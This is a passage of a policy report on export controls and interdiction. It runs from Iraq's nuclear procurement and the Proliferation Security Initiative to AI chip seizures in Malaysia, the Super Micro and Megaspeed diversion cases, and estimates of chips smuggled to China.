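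The control lists also left out dual-use equipment. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) began in 1975, after India's nuclear test, published its first guidelines in 1978, and was then inactive until 1991. The guidelines covered goods made specially for nuclear use, which exporters should supply only under international inspection. The IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), which reproduces the NSG's own history, reports that a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had bought unlisted dual-use goods and used them to build items that were on the list. It doesn't name the country, but the description fits Iraq.

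### Refused, delayed or displaced

The number of refusals is a poor measure of how well export controls worked. From October 1987 to August 1990, the United States received 410 applications to export nuclear-related dual-use goods to Iraqi buyers. Officials approved 253 and formally denied only 20. The other 137 ended without a decision, for example because officials returned the application or the exporter cancelled it.

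One of the denials blocked an American supplier from selling two turning machines that could make nuclear weapon parts to a body called the Saddam General Establishment. Whether this hurt the programme depends on whether Iraq found similar machines elsewhere.

Counting refusals also misses the buyers who never applied. Between 1985 and 1992, the United States licensed only one export of maraging steel, a very strong steel used in some centrifuge rotors. Energy Department officials told GAO that illegitimate buyers knew such applications would fail. The controls seem to have deterred these buyers from applying, but they still had a reason to look for a less careful seller.

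The first refusal only delayed the sale of grinding machines to Pakistan, because the same supplier later got a licence. Delay still has some value. GAO lists gaining time for diplomacy among the purposes of controls, along with raising a buyer's costs. Iraqi officials also worried about delay. According to exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*, they decided in late 1988 to buy manufacturing equipment before they had a tested centrifuge, partly because waiting would give Western intelligence more time to interfere. They accepted the risk that a design change would make some of the equipment useless.

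A displaced sale is one that moves to another supplier. In 1987 Hamza's team asked two German companies, Degussa and Leybold, for a foundry to shape uranium into weapon parts, and said it was for tungsten. By Hamza's account, the companies' representatives realized the story was false but were willing to sell anyway. They bid $120 million, or $200 million with the buildings included. Iraq turned them down, partly because so many visiting Germans would have exposed the site. After 1989 Iraq used the bid as a guide to what it needed and bought foundry equipment piece by piece from several countries.

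No licensing officer had refused the foundry, so Iraq chose to make this switch. It delayed Iraq, but it also replaced one conspicuous purchase with many small ones. By contrast, the embargo that followed the invasion of Kuwait stopped a Swiss machine for winding carbon-fibre rotors from reaching Iraq. An embargo stops sales from every supplier that obeys it, and officials don't have to work out what each machine is for.

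### Closing the gaps after 1991

The NSG agreed on a second list, for dual-use goods, at a meeting in Warsaw in 1992. NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* says the list covers 67 categories. Members also agreed to tell each other when they refused a dual-use export, and to consult the refusing government before approving the same kind of transfer themselves. This rule was meant to stop a buyer refused in one country from getting the goods in another. RUSI's *The nuclear black market* explains that buyers often send the same request to several suppliers.

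If Germany had refused a licence for a furnace and the buyer then applied in Switzerland, the 1992 rule meant Swiss officials would have to consult Germany before deciding, though they could still approve the sale. The NSG has 48 member governments (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026). It takes no joint decisions on licences, and its guidelines bind members only through their own laws. The rule also applies only after a formal refusal, so if a company quietly ignores an enquiry, governments may have nothing to share.

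In 2004 the NSG asked its members to adopt a catch-all as well. American rules had contained one for years. Germany, embarrassed by what its companies had sold to Iraq, made exporters set up strict internal controls. German courts also punished some of the sellers. In 1994 they convicted senior H+H officials of breaking export laws on conventional arms and missiles, according to exportcontrols.info.

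Some controls became looser over the same period. Computers made up 86 per cent of the nuclear-related licences that the United States issued for 36 countries of concern between 1985 and 1992. Washington relaxed the rules for computers in 1987 and 1990, and in October 1993 it dropped the nuclear licence requirement for all computers less powerful than supercomputers. One aim was to help American companies sell more computers.

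The tighter rules also applied mainly to established suppliers. In *Proliferation Rings*, Braun and Chyba (2004) warned that countries such as Pakistan and North Korea were increasingly trading with one another, which could eventually make export controls "moot". The Khan network supports part of their argument, but it still needed European expertise.

### Resolution 1540 and its enforcement

In 2004, the UN Security Council tried to extend export controls to every country by adopting Resolution 1540. The resolution requires all states, not just the rich suppliers in the NSG, to adopt and enforce domestic controls against the spread of nuclear weapons, including checks on end users. But each state still has to write its own laws, pay its own inspectors and bring its own prosecutions.

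Enforcement is uneven even where the laws are well developed. *Investigating 21st Century Proliferation Pathways*, a doctoral dissertation (Starks, 2024), cites a European Commission report in which EU members recorded 78 breaches of export control rules but only seven criminal penalties. Starks attributes the shortage of public cases partly to customs officers with other priorities, judges with little experience of export law and rules that make guilt hard to prove. Some of the breaches may have been honest mistakes, so these figures don't show how many smugglers escaped punishment.

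### Tips, money and UN investigators

Suppliers often notice a nuclear buyer before any government does, but this helps only if they tell someone who can act. In 1989, 22 members of Iraq's centrifuge programme took a training course at Interatom, a German company that built equipment for Urenco. They asked about vacuum conditions they did not need, pretended to be disappointed when Interatom could not cover these, and "settled" for the conditions found in a centrifuge. An Interatom official became suspicious and raised it with one of the Iraqi leaders, who told his colleagues to be more careful.

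Banks can see who is paying for a machine even when its description is false. When German banks declined to lend H+H the money to build the machines for Iraq, Nassr, an Iraqi arms enterprise, offered to lend it 5.5 million Deutschmarks on condition that an Iraqi subsidiary own half of H+H for ten years. The money arrived within days. The banks' refusal didn't stop the sale, but it led to a payment from Iraq and a change of ownership. An investigator looking for either could have asked why Iraq was investing so much in a tiny toolmaker.

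UN investigators can compare evidence from many countries, which national prosecutors can rarely do. The IAEA team in Iraq produced the most detailed public account of a secret nuclear buying effort, but it had the authority of a Security Council that had just authorised a war. The expert panels that monitor sanctions can continue only as long as the Council agrees to keep them.

That agreement has broken down over Iran. The Council's sanctions committee, set up in 2006, lapsed after the 2015 nuclear deal and formally returned when UN sanctions came back into force in 2025. Russia and China dispute that the sanctions returned lawfully. In March 2026 they tried to block a Council discussion of the committee and lost 11 to 2, Dawn reported. In September the committee still had no chair or expert panel, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions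 committee* (2026). Britain maintains that every UN member must enforce the sanctions anyway.

The panel on North Korea also ended in April 2024, after Russia vetoed its renewal in March. The veto left the sanctions in place.

### Finding buyers in shipping records

Private researchers can do some of this work with commercial data. *Signals in the Noise* (Arterburn, Dumbacher and Stoutland, 2021) describes a two-year pilot by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and C4ADS, two American non-profits. The pilot used shipping records that name the sender and receiver of each consignment.

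The researchers first searched for the product codes of controlled goods, but this was of little use for finding new suspects because the codes are too broad. They had more success following links between buyers and suppliers. For Pakistan, they started with 55 organisations that the American or Japanese government had identified as nuclear buyers, found the foreign companies that supplied them, and then looked for other Pakistani customers of the same suppliers. This gave them 3,080 new names. The US government later added at least six of the companies they had rated particularly risky to its Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations.

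They also trained a machine-learning model to reproduce the pattern of normal trade, using shipments that had no known link to a weapons programme. Shipments the model reproduced badly were worth a closer look. It produced 50 leads from 4.3 million rows of data, and at least four of the companies later appeared on the Entity List. One lead was a company half an hour from a known enrichment site that had imported lathes, valves and measuring devices. A search of known buyers' suppliers had missed this company because it did not trade with any of those suppliers.

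The later listings are encouraging but a modest test, because Arterburn and colleagues do not show how many of the remaining leads were innocent, and a government listing does not prove guilt. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, told Physics Today that the pilot had identified "certain limited cases" where machine learning was useful.

The findings can also come too late. In the pilot's fastest example, analysts circulated them within two days after a suspicious shipment arrived in the buyer's country. The method therefore seems better at helping officials refuse the next order than at stopping the current one. Buyers can also change their suppliers or company names once they know what analysts look for, and governments can restrict access to the records.

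### Do export control clubs help?

Starks tried to answer this question statistically. He broke 816 case documents that the US Commerce Department published on export violations between 2007 and 2022 into 1,397 "pathways", each an item and the route it took. About 70 per cent went straight from the United States to their final destination. Iran was the most common destination, and the United Arab Emirates was by far the most common stop on the way.

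For the dual-use cases, Starks built a network of countries linked by illegal shipments. He used a model to compare it with simulated networks and see which traits make a link between two countries more likely. One trait was how many of the four main export control groups a country belonged to. The NSG is one of these groups, and the others cover missiles, chemical and biological goods, and conventional arms with related dual-use technology.

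In his first model, membership had no significant effect. His second model treated receiving illegal goods and sending them on as separate outcomes. Countries that belonged to more of the groups were more likely to receive illegal shipments, but membership made no clear difference to whether they sent any.

This result does not show that membership in the groups attracts smugglers. Starks thinks transit countries probably explain it, since goods bound for a member country usually face less scrutiny, which smugglers can exploit. Member governments may also cooperate more with American investigators, which would make their cases more likely to come to light. The data cover only violations of US law that American officials detected and published, so they cannot show how many buyers gave up or bought from another country.

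## When does seizing shipments in transit work?

When goods get past a licensing office, a government can still try to stop, search or seize them on their way to a barred buyer. Officials call this interdiction. It works best when officials already know which container to look for, local law lets them open it, and the buyer would struggle to replace what is inside. Some nuclear parts are hard to replace, but a buyer who loses an AI chip can usually use any other chip of the same model.

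### The So San

In December 2002, Spanish naval forces acting on an American intelligence tip boarded the So San, a North Korean-owned freighter bound for Yemen. They found 15 Scud missiles, 15 warheads and missile fuel under bags of cement. Yemen had bought them legally. Spain and the United States had no grounds to keep the cargo, so they let the ship deliver it. Yemen reportedly promised not to pass the missiles on or buy more from North Korea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (2018).

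Even the search had a weak legal basis. The ship flew no flag, and a navy may board a ship that seems to have no nationality to find out whether it has one. But in *The Proliferation Security Initiative*, Dunne (2013), who used to run counterproliferation policy at Britain's customs service, finds it hard to see how searching the hold helped to establish the ship's nationality.

### Who may board a ship at sea?

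On the high seas, a merchant ship is under the sole authority of the country whose flag it flies, known as the flag state. Another country's navy needs the flag state's permission to board. The exceptions cover piracy, the slave trade, unauthorised broadcasting and ships without a nationality, but not the transport of nuclear weapon parts. A coastal state has more power within its territorial waters, which reach up to 12 nautical miles from shore. Even there, a foreign ship that is only passing through has a right of "innocent passage", which most governments think protects it from a search for weapons cargo.

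The United States has tried to get permission in advance by signing boarding agreements with 11 flag states, including Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, which had the three largest registries by tonnage in 2018. The flag state typically has two hours to refuse a request. These agreements may let the navy board a ship but not keep its cargo, and Dunne found no public record of how often anyone had used them. A 2005 protocol to a treaty on maritime safety made it an offence to ship weapons of mass destruction, or equipment intended for making them, but it also relies on the flag state's consent.

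Government ships and aircraft are exempt from all this. In 2002 a Pakistani military transport plane reportedly collected missiles in North Korea, and no other country could lawfully have stopped it. Blockades are a separate case. US forces seized the Iranian-flagged container ship Touska near the Strait of Hormuz after it, according to Washington, tried to run a blockade. Particle.news' *China Rejects Trump's Claim on Seized Iranian Ship* reports that China's foreign ministry objected to interference with normal trade.

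Governments may not interdict a suspect civilian plane in international airspace, but they can refuse to let it cross their territory or make it land for inspection first. Turkey once gave an Iranian aircraft bound for Syria permission to cross on condition that it stop at Diyarbakir, where officials found small arms, ammunition and mortar shells.

### Why most seizures happen in port

High-seas interdictions are extremely rare, according to Dunne. Most cases involve containers of dual-use goods that are about to leave a port or are changing ships there. A boarding party at sea may be unable to reach and open one container in a stack, and the ship's manifest seldom has enough detail to show that the goods are suspicious. In port, customs officers can unload the container and search it under their ordinary powers. The easiest way to get a ship into port is to ask its owner, as the Americans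 did with the BBC China.

Officers have the least time when a container stays aboard during a short port call, because they have to find it on the manifest and get it off before the ship sails. A container that is changing ships may sit on the quay or in a warehouse for much longer.

Local law can still make seizure difficult. Many countries require no licence for goods that are only passing through, unless the goods break UN sanctions or are going to a weapons programme. In some countries the customs service also has to pay the costs if it holds a shipment that turns out to be legal. Dunne says this has made officials reluctant to search for suspect cargo, and some will act only on evidence of an offence, so a specific tip is often more useful than naval force.

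### The Proliferation Security Initiative

President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) in Krakow on 31 May 2003, less than six months after the So San sailed on to Yemen. Eleven countries agreed on its principles that September. They promised to stop shipments related to weapons of mass destruction, exchange information quickly and strengthen their laws. They also agreed to search their own suspect ships, to consider letting other countries search them, and to inspect suspect cargo in their ports and airports.

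All of this is voluntary. The PSI has no secretariat or budget, and it gives nobody new legal powers. If the So San sailed again under the flag of Cambodia, where Dunne says it was registered, Spain would still need Cambodia's permission to board. The grounds for seizing the missiles would come from later UN resolutions on North Korea, but only if Cambodia had written those resolutions into its own law.

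The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) can make cooperation faster. Its members name officials whom others can contact, hold exercises and look for any lawful reason to stop a cargo, much as a police officer might stop a suspect's car for a broken tail light. The PSI's *Endorsing States List* (2024) had 116 names by November 2024, including the Holy See. It includes Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, all important trading hubs, but not China, India or Indonesia. Russia was on the list in 2013 but is no longer on it.

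### How many shipments has the PSI stopped?

In May 2005 Condoleezza Rice, then US secretary of state, said that the United States and ten partners in the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) had cooperated on 11 successful efforts in nine months. A year later Robert Joseph, a senior State Department official, cited roughly two dozen occasions of cooperation between April 2005 and April 2006. In July 2006 he said the PSI had helped to stop more than 30 shipments, and mentioned goods for Iran's missile programme and equipment related to heavy water, which some nuclear reactors use. Officials gave too little detail for outsiders to check the totals. The Arms Control Association reported that Joseph defended the secrecy by saying it gave smugglers less insight into how to avoid detection.

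The Congressional Research Service points out that these interdictions might have happened without the PSI. Even a rise in interdictions could mean that smugglers were sending more goods or that intelligence had improved. There is also no agreed definition of a PSI interdiction, since countries had been stopping suspect cargo together for years before the PSI.

Stephen Rademaker, then an assistant secretary of state, called the number of operations a "bizarre measure of success". He had a point, because a count can't show whether countries have become more ready to act or smugglers have been deterred. But his colleagues had been using counts to promote the initiative.

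Their favourite example was the ship BBC China. Rice and John Bolton, the State Department's head of arms control, credited the PSI with stopping the centrifuge parts it was carrying to Libya. John Wolf, the assistant secretary for nonproliferation at the time, disagreed, saying the operation was "separate" and came out of earlier work to track the Khan network, as Boese reported in *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented*. A foreign official familiar with the operation called it "in the spirit of PSI" but not a PSI operation. Rice was still calling the seizure a PSI success on 27 May 2005, but four days later she said only that the PSI had provided a "framework for action".

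Wolf's account fits the dates better. Western agencies had been watching the Libyan deal since 2000, and the founding members had agreed the PSI's principles only a month before the ship reached Taranto. The diversion needed a cooperative shipowner and a friendly port, which governments could have arranged without the PSI. Germany and Italy were founding members, so the contacts they made through it may have helped, but nobody has shown that they did. Wolf still told Boese that the PSI was "very important" if governments made it work.

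### Searching for chips at an airport

Malaysia has seized AI chips in transit. On 5 June 2026, its customs officers found 72 servers containing advanced AI chips in the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur's airport. The servers had arrived by air labeled as "computer components" and were bound for another Asian country. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) gives their value in Singapore dollars, equivalent to about 13 million US dollars. On 15 October, officers found 30 more servers in the same zone, worth about $12.2 million and labeled as electric components.

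The main problem was that the shippers had no permit to send the servers on from the zone. Malaysia began requiring permits for such shipments of high-performance American chips only in 2025, under American pressure. Before then, an officer who opened the same crates might have had only a false customs declaration to act on. The UN resolutions, the 2005 protocol and the PSI's principles don't help, because they deal with weapons of mass destruction and the goods used to make them.

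The rules on boarding ships matter less for chips, since smugglers can send them by air. Thirty servers worth $12.2 million are a small load for a cargo plane, and a plane may be on the ground for only a few hours. Radiation detectors can't detect chips, and a server with restricted chips can look much like one that anybody may buy. Unless they have a tip, officers have to open the crate and check the model. A mistaken seizure could also be expensive where customs has to compensate the owner, because the hardware is worth so much and newer chips soon overtake it.

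### What if customs caught one shipment in ten?

An example with invented numbers shows why the same seizure rate can do more damage to a centrifuge plant than to a chip buyer. Suppose a network sends 20 shipments and officials have a 10 per cent chance of catching each one, whatever happens to the others. The chance that all 20 get through is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 per cent, so the chance that officials catch at least one is about 88 per cent.

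If a buyer needs 20 shipments and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of being seized, the effect depends on what they contain. When each holds a different part that the plant can't do without, the buyer completes the plant only 12 per cent of the time. A buyer of interchangeable chips still receives 18 shipments on average and can run most of the planned computing.

However, a nuclear buyer can order a missing part again. If the buyer can replace each lost shipment once, and the replacement runs the same 10 per cent risk of seizure, each part has a 99 per cent chance of arriving. The chance of completing the plant then rises from 12 to 82 per cent.

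| After a seizure | Chance that all 20 loads arrive | Average share delivered |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer does not reorder | 12% | 90% |
| The buyer can replace each lost load once | 82% | 99% |
| The first seizure closes the whole network | 12% | 40% |

Losing a nuclear shipment does lasting damage mainly when the part is hard to replace. Centrifuge rotors were hard for Libya to get, and its suppliers never managed to deliver them. Ordinary pumps and valves were probably not hard to replace, but reordering still takes time and gives the authorities another chance to notice.

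If the network sends its shipments one after another and the first seizure ends the whole business, the buyer gets about eight loads on average instead of 18 (last row of the table). For chips, ending the business has a far bigger effect than the loss of the seized goods, because a smuggler who loses only one load in ten can make up for it by sending about 11 per cent more.

Judging by the real figures, seizures also seem to have stopped only a small share of smuggled chips. Many AI servers hold eight chips, and if the seized servers did too, the two Malaysian seizures took 816. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) estimates that smugglers may have moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024. Even at the bottom of that range, 816 chips would be about 8 per cent of a year's total.

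Investigators can learn much more than that from a seizure. The paperwork names a shipper and a receiver, and the manufacturer may be able to trace serial numbers to the first customer. After each Malaysian seizure, officials questioned a local company that had helped move the goods. They now link the October shipment to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including the one in June, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

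That is useful intelligence, but it suggests the syndicate was still operating four months after losing 72 servers. The average of eight loads is therefore a best case. A chip ring may also be easier to replace than Khan's network, because it needs buyers and freight agents but no centrifuge engineers.

### Has anyone proposed a PSI for chips?

No prominent proposal seems to take the PSI as its model, though several cover parts of the same job. The closest is Harithas's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, which proposes regional units where experts from BIS, the American export control agency, would work with local customs officers on intelligence, interdiction and investigations. Approved logistics firms would carry the chips and tell BIS when a consignment failed to arrive on time. These reports would help officers decide whose crates to open,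 which is the hardest part of an airport search.

Other proposals are broader and do not focus on catching shipments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes tracking chips and studying smuggling routes among its preparatory steps. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a Secure Chips Agreement that would let countries buy large numbers of advanced chips if they accepted checks on their safety and security practices. Pax Silica, an American-led economic security coalition, might offer a starting point, since its declaration recognises the importance of cooperating on enforcement, according to Asia Times.

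A working arrangement would need a permit rule like Malaysia's in every major transit hub, or smugglers could move to an airport without one. It would also need officials who can answer a request while the plane is still on the ground, and some protection for customs services that in good faith hold a shipment that turns out to be legal. Members would have to agree in advance to give each other's prosecutors evidence, which the Americans often refused to do in the Khan cases. China would not have to join, but members would have to act before the chips left for China, because they could not lawfully stop the plane in international airspace or seize its cargo after it landed.

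## How do restricted AI chips reach barred buyers?

Restricted chips that reach China usually seem to start with an ordinary sale. A manufacturer fills an order from a company that is legally allowed to buy, and someone later sends the goods on to a barred buyer. Officials call this diversion. In the largest case so far, American prosecutors allege that a co-founder of Super Micro, a Californian server maker, helped divert the company's products to China.

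### Who sells to whom

Nvidia designs the chips, and other companies often build them into servers, the computers that fill a data centre. The server makers sell to resellers and to cloud companies, which rent out computing power. A customer in China can then buy the machines from a broker.

Harithas divides the smuggling route into four stages: the first purchase, getting past customs controls, leaving port, and transshipment. The smuggler first needs a customer the seller will accept, often a company outside China that claims it will use the chips itself. Customs paperwork may then misstate the crate's contents or recipient. After leaving port, the crate goes to a third country, where someone can repack it and send it on. Harithas counts 11 tactics in all and thinks evasion is probably more common than people suspect, partly because smugglers can combine tactics. For example, a smuggler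 can use a front company, a false label and a stop in a third country to get past three different checks.

Some of these stages can look like normal trade. The servers that Malaysian officers seized in 2026 had vague or misleading labels. In the Super Micro case, however, the servers went to a real customer through the manufacturer's own sales channels, and the alleged lie was about who would use them, so an American customs officer who opened a crate might have found nothing wrong.

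Restricted chips are sold fairly openly inside China. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, collects journalists' findings. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors and contacted 25 of them, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have restricted chips. Many sellers had only dozens of chips, but one told the Times about orders for 200 or 300 at a time, and another described a single order for 2,000.

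A large order can attract attention. A broker who called himself William arranged a $120 million purchase of 2,400 chips for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. The order was so large that Nvidia had to send staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI still lists the chips among those allegedly diverted.

### The Super Micro servers

Prosecutors filed the first Super Micro indictment on 17 March 2026 and unsealed it two days later, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). They charged three men. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Super Micro's co-founder, sat on its board and ran business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in the Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

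In *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that Liaw and Chang dealt with brokers who had customers in China and got executives at a Southeast Asian company, "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. Prosecutors say Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its site in Taiwan, and from there they went to Company-1. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes to be sent to China. The defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly forged records to persuade Super Micro's export compliance staff that Company-1 was the final user.

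Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone, but they give no total for the two years. Epoch AI assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth went there. It quotes a passage of the indictment according to which Company-1 could not have stored or used everything it ordered, and most of the servers went to China.

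The alleged cover-up relied on thousands of "dummy" servers, which were non-working replicas. When Super Micro's auditors came to check Company-1's purchases in August 2025, the defendants allegedly had dummies waiting in a rented warehouse because the real machines had already gone. Prosecutors say that Sun and another broker later prepared for a US Commerce Department inspection by using a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the dummies and their boxes. Surveillance cameras in the warehouse recorded them doing this.

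American embassy staff who visited nuclear buyers in the early 1990s often lacked the knowledge to recognise a diversion. A similar weakness would have helped the dummies pass inspection, since an inspector who reads only the serial numbers on the stickers does not check the chips themselves. The audit also came about three months after the $510 million worth of servers had allegedly left for China, so even a perfect inspection would have been too late to prevent the loss.

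The March 2026 announcement does not explain how investigators first learned of the scheme. Epoch AI mentions that BIS put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to Company-1 long before the charges became public. Officials therefore already had suspicions by then, though it is unclear whether those suspicions led to the inspection or came from it.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 under a deal with prosecutors, according to *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). He will be sentenced in September 2027. *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (China Economic Review, 2026) lists four counts against him, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, which was not among the three charges announced in March. It also dates the start of the alleged scheme to around October 2023, the month Washington tightened its chip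 controls.

Liaw has pleaded not guilty and has left Super Micro's board. Chang has not appeared in court. The company is not a defendant. It said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme and that it was working with investigators. Sun's plea is strong evidence that people diverted servers to China, but no court has decided whether Liaw was involved.

### How Megaspeed came into the case

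On 8 December 2026 prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaces the earlier charges in a case. They added Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese citizen, as a defendant and linked the alleged scheme to Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), Shao placed orders through his own companies to hide that the servers were for Megaspeed and customers in China, some with ties to the Chinese military. Scribner (2026), in *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*, adds that Shao allegedly financed purchases for Megaspeed.

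Shao faces three conspiracy charges with a combined maximum of 30 years in prison. But the United States has not caught him or Chang, so Liaw is the only one of the three current defendants within the court's reach. Megaspeed is not a defendant.

Megaspeed had attracted suspicion well before these charges. Bloomberg reported that the company, founded in 2023, had imported Nvidia hardware worth at least $4.6 billion by November 2025, containing at least 136,000 chips. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000 chips, some 50,000 fewer than the company had reportedly imported.

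The gap is a good reason to investigate but doesn't show that the chips are in China. Some could have been in storage or on their way to a data centre, and Megaspeed could have sold some to a lawful buyer. Epoch AI allows for this by assuming that anywhere between none and all of the 50,000 were diverted.

In 2026 Indonesian police searched the office of Megaspeed's local subsidiary at the request of the FBI, which wanted to trace Nvidia chips that Megaspeed had bought. AsiaOne's *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026) attributes this to an Indonesian official who asked not to be named. The police found empty server racks, which could mean that someone had moved the servers or that the data centre had never received them.

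Megaspeed's case seems to have come to light through a comparison of what the company imported with what Nvidia could find. The Super Micro dummies show how a smuggler might defeat that comparison, by making it look as if Nvidia had found everything.

### What did Nvidia check?

Nvidia reviewed Megaspeed before accepting it as a customer. Tim Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer, told a House committee that Megaspeed's lack of revenue or a clear ownership structure had raised no serious concerns, according to Reuters' *US charges person working on behalf of Megaspeed with diverting Nvidia technology* (2026). The committee released the testimony on 7 December.

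A customer's lack of revenue is easier to excuse than unclear ownership. A new cloud company needs chips before it can earn revenue, so many honest ones would fail a strict test of past sales. But a supplier that does not know who owns its customer cannot be sure whether the sale needs a licence.

Four days earlier Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had testified to the Senate Banking Committee about smuggling and the sales to Megaspeed. The Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said in his opening statement that the committee had seen troubling reports of chips going to Chinese-owned companies, and told Nvidia to preserve all its records on the matter (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He also complained that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, which is a separate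 issue because much of that use was lawful. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of raising Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security and asked why the government had let him.

Huang has acknowledged a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. That relationship could have made Nvidia's staff less willing to challenge Megaspeed during vetting. The Justice Department has said it has no evidence that Huang broke the law.

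Whatever its executives knew, Nvidia has a commercial incentive not to look closely at its customers. It is paid when it sells a chip, wherever the chip ends up, and closer checks on a customer can only lose it a sale. Nuclear suppliers had the same incentive when Iraq was trying to buy machine tools. Nvidia has more means to check, because it can send its own engineers to a customer's data centre, as it did with Megaspeed.

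### Taiwan, California and Thailand

In August 2026 Taiwan also indicted nine people who allegedly helped forge documents to cover up exports of advanced servers to China. They include a senior manager at Nvidia and two Super Micro employees, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026). The servers contained Nvidia's B300 GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*. If the charges are true, employees of the companies that supply the goods helped to deceive customs.

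Around the start of October, American prosecutors charged a California man, Greg Lui, with sending $300 million worth of AI servers to China. Constantin cites the charge as a sign that smuggling cases are "piling up".

In another case, prosecutors charged Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English with seeking millions of dollars' worth of restricted chips from a Californian hardware company and planning to send them to China through Thailand, according to MCAC's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* (2026). The alleged attempt is a more familiar kind of smuggling, in which outsiders try to fool a supplier, whereas Liaw and Chang were insiders at theirs.

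### How many chips get through?

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers estimate the total from the cases and sellers they know about. The best-known early figure comes from CNAS, which in June 2025 estimated that about 140,000 chips had reached China illegally in 2024. CNAS multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sold.

The number of sellers and the number of chips each one handles are both very uncertain. Epoch AI, which reuses much of the method, estimates that there were between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024, each handling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying the two low ends gives a total of about 8,000 chips, and multiplying the two high ends gives 1.8 million. Both figures are unlikely to be at the same extreme, so Epoch AI's published range is narrower, at roughly 20,000 to 800,000 chips with 90 per cent confidence.

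In April 2026 Epoch AI published its own estimate for 2024 and 2025 together. It measures computing power in "H100-equivalents", where one unit is the capacity of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Because newer chips are more powerful, the roughly 80,000 chips in the Super Micro case, about half of them Nvidia's newer B200, count as 141,000 H100-equivalents.

The researchers estimated the total in two ways, one based on diversion and the other on resale. For diversion, they listed every case in indictments and news reports, from a college student with six chips to Super Micro. They reduced the sum of these cases to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it to allow for undiscovered smuggling. For resale, they multiplied the number of sellers by the sales per seller, as CNAS had done, and added an allowance for chips that never pass through a visible seller. For both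 estimates, they ran a simulation that repeatedly picks a plausible value for each unknown and records the spread of the results.

The middle estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents from the diversion side and 700,000 from the resale side. Combining the two gave 660,000, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Most of the uncertainty about how many chips are diverted comes from not knowing how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's middle guess is that outsiders detect about a quarter of it, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent. Suppose the known cases put 150,000 chips in China. If they are 80 per cent of the trade, the true total is about 190,000, and if they are 10 per cent, it is 1.5 million. Epoch AI based its middle guess partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud, where investigators who catch one offence can often uncover earlier ones. That comparison seems fair for a company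 like Company-1, which kept placing orders, but weaker for a traveller with a few chips in a bag.

The blended range is narrower than the range of either estimate, which may overstate how much the researchers know. Averaging two estimates reduces the error when their mistakes are independent, but these two use some of the same reported cases, and both depend on what journalists managed to find.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, made another estimate by projecting the CNAS figure into 2025. The table compares the three estimates by number of chips, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets.

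| Year | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS: 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk: 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) |

The three estimates agree, but ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS model, so all three could be wrong in the same direction. The rise from 2024 to 2025 is more believable, because Chinese buyers lost a legal source of chips when Washington restricted Nvidia's H20 in April 2025. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips over the next three months. That period overlaps with the weeks in which Company-1 allegedly sent $510 million worth of servers to China, so both figures may include some of the same machines.

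### What share of China's computing power?

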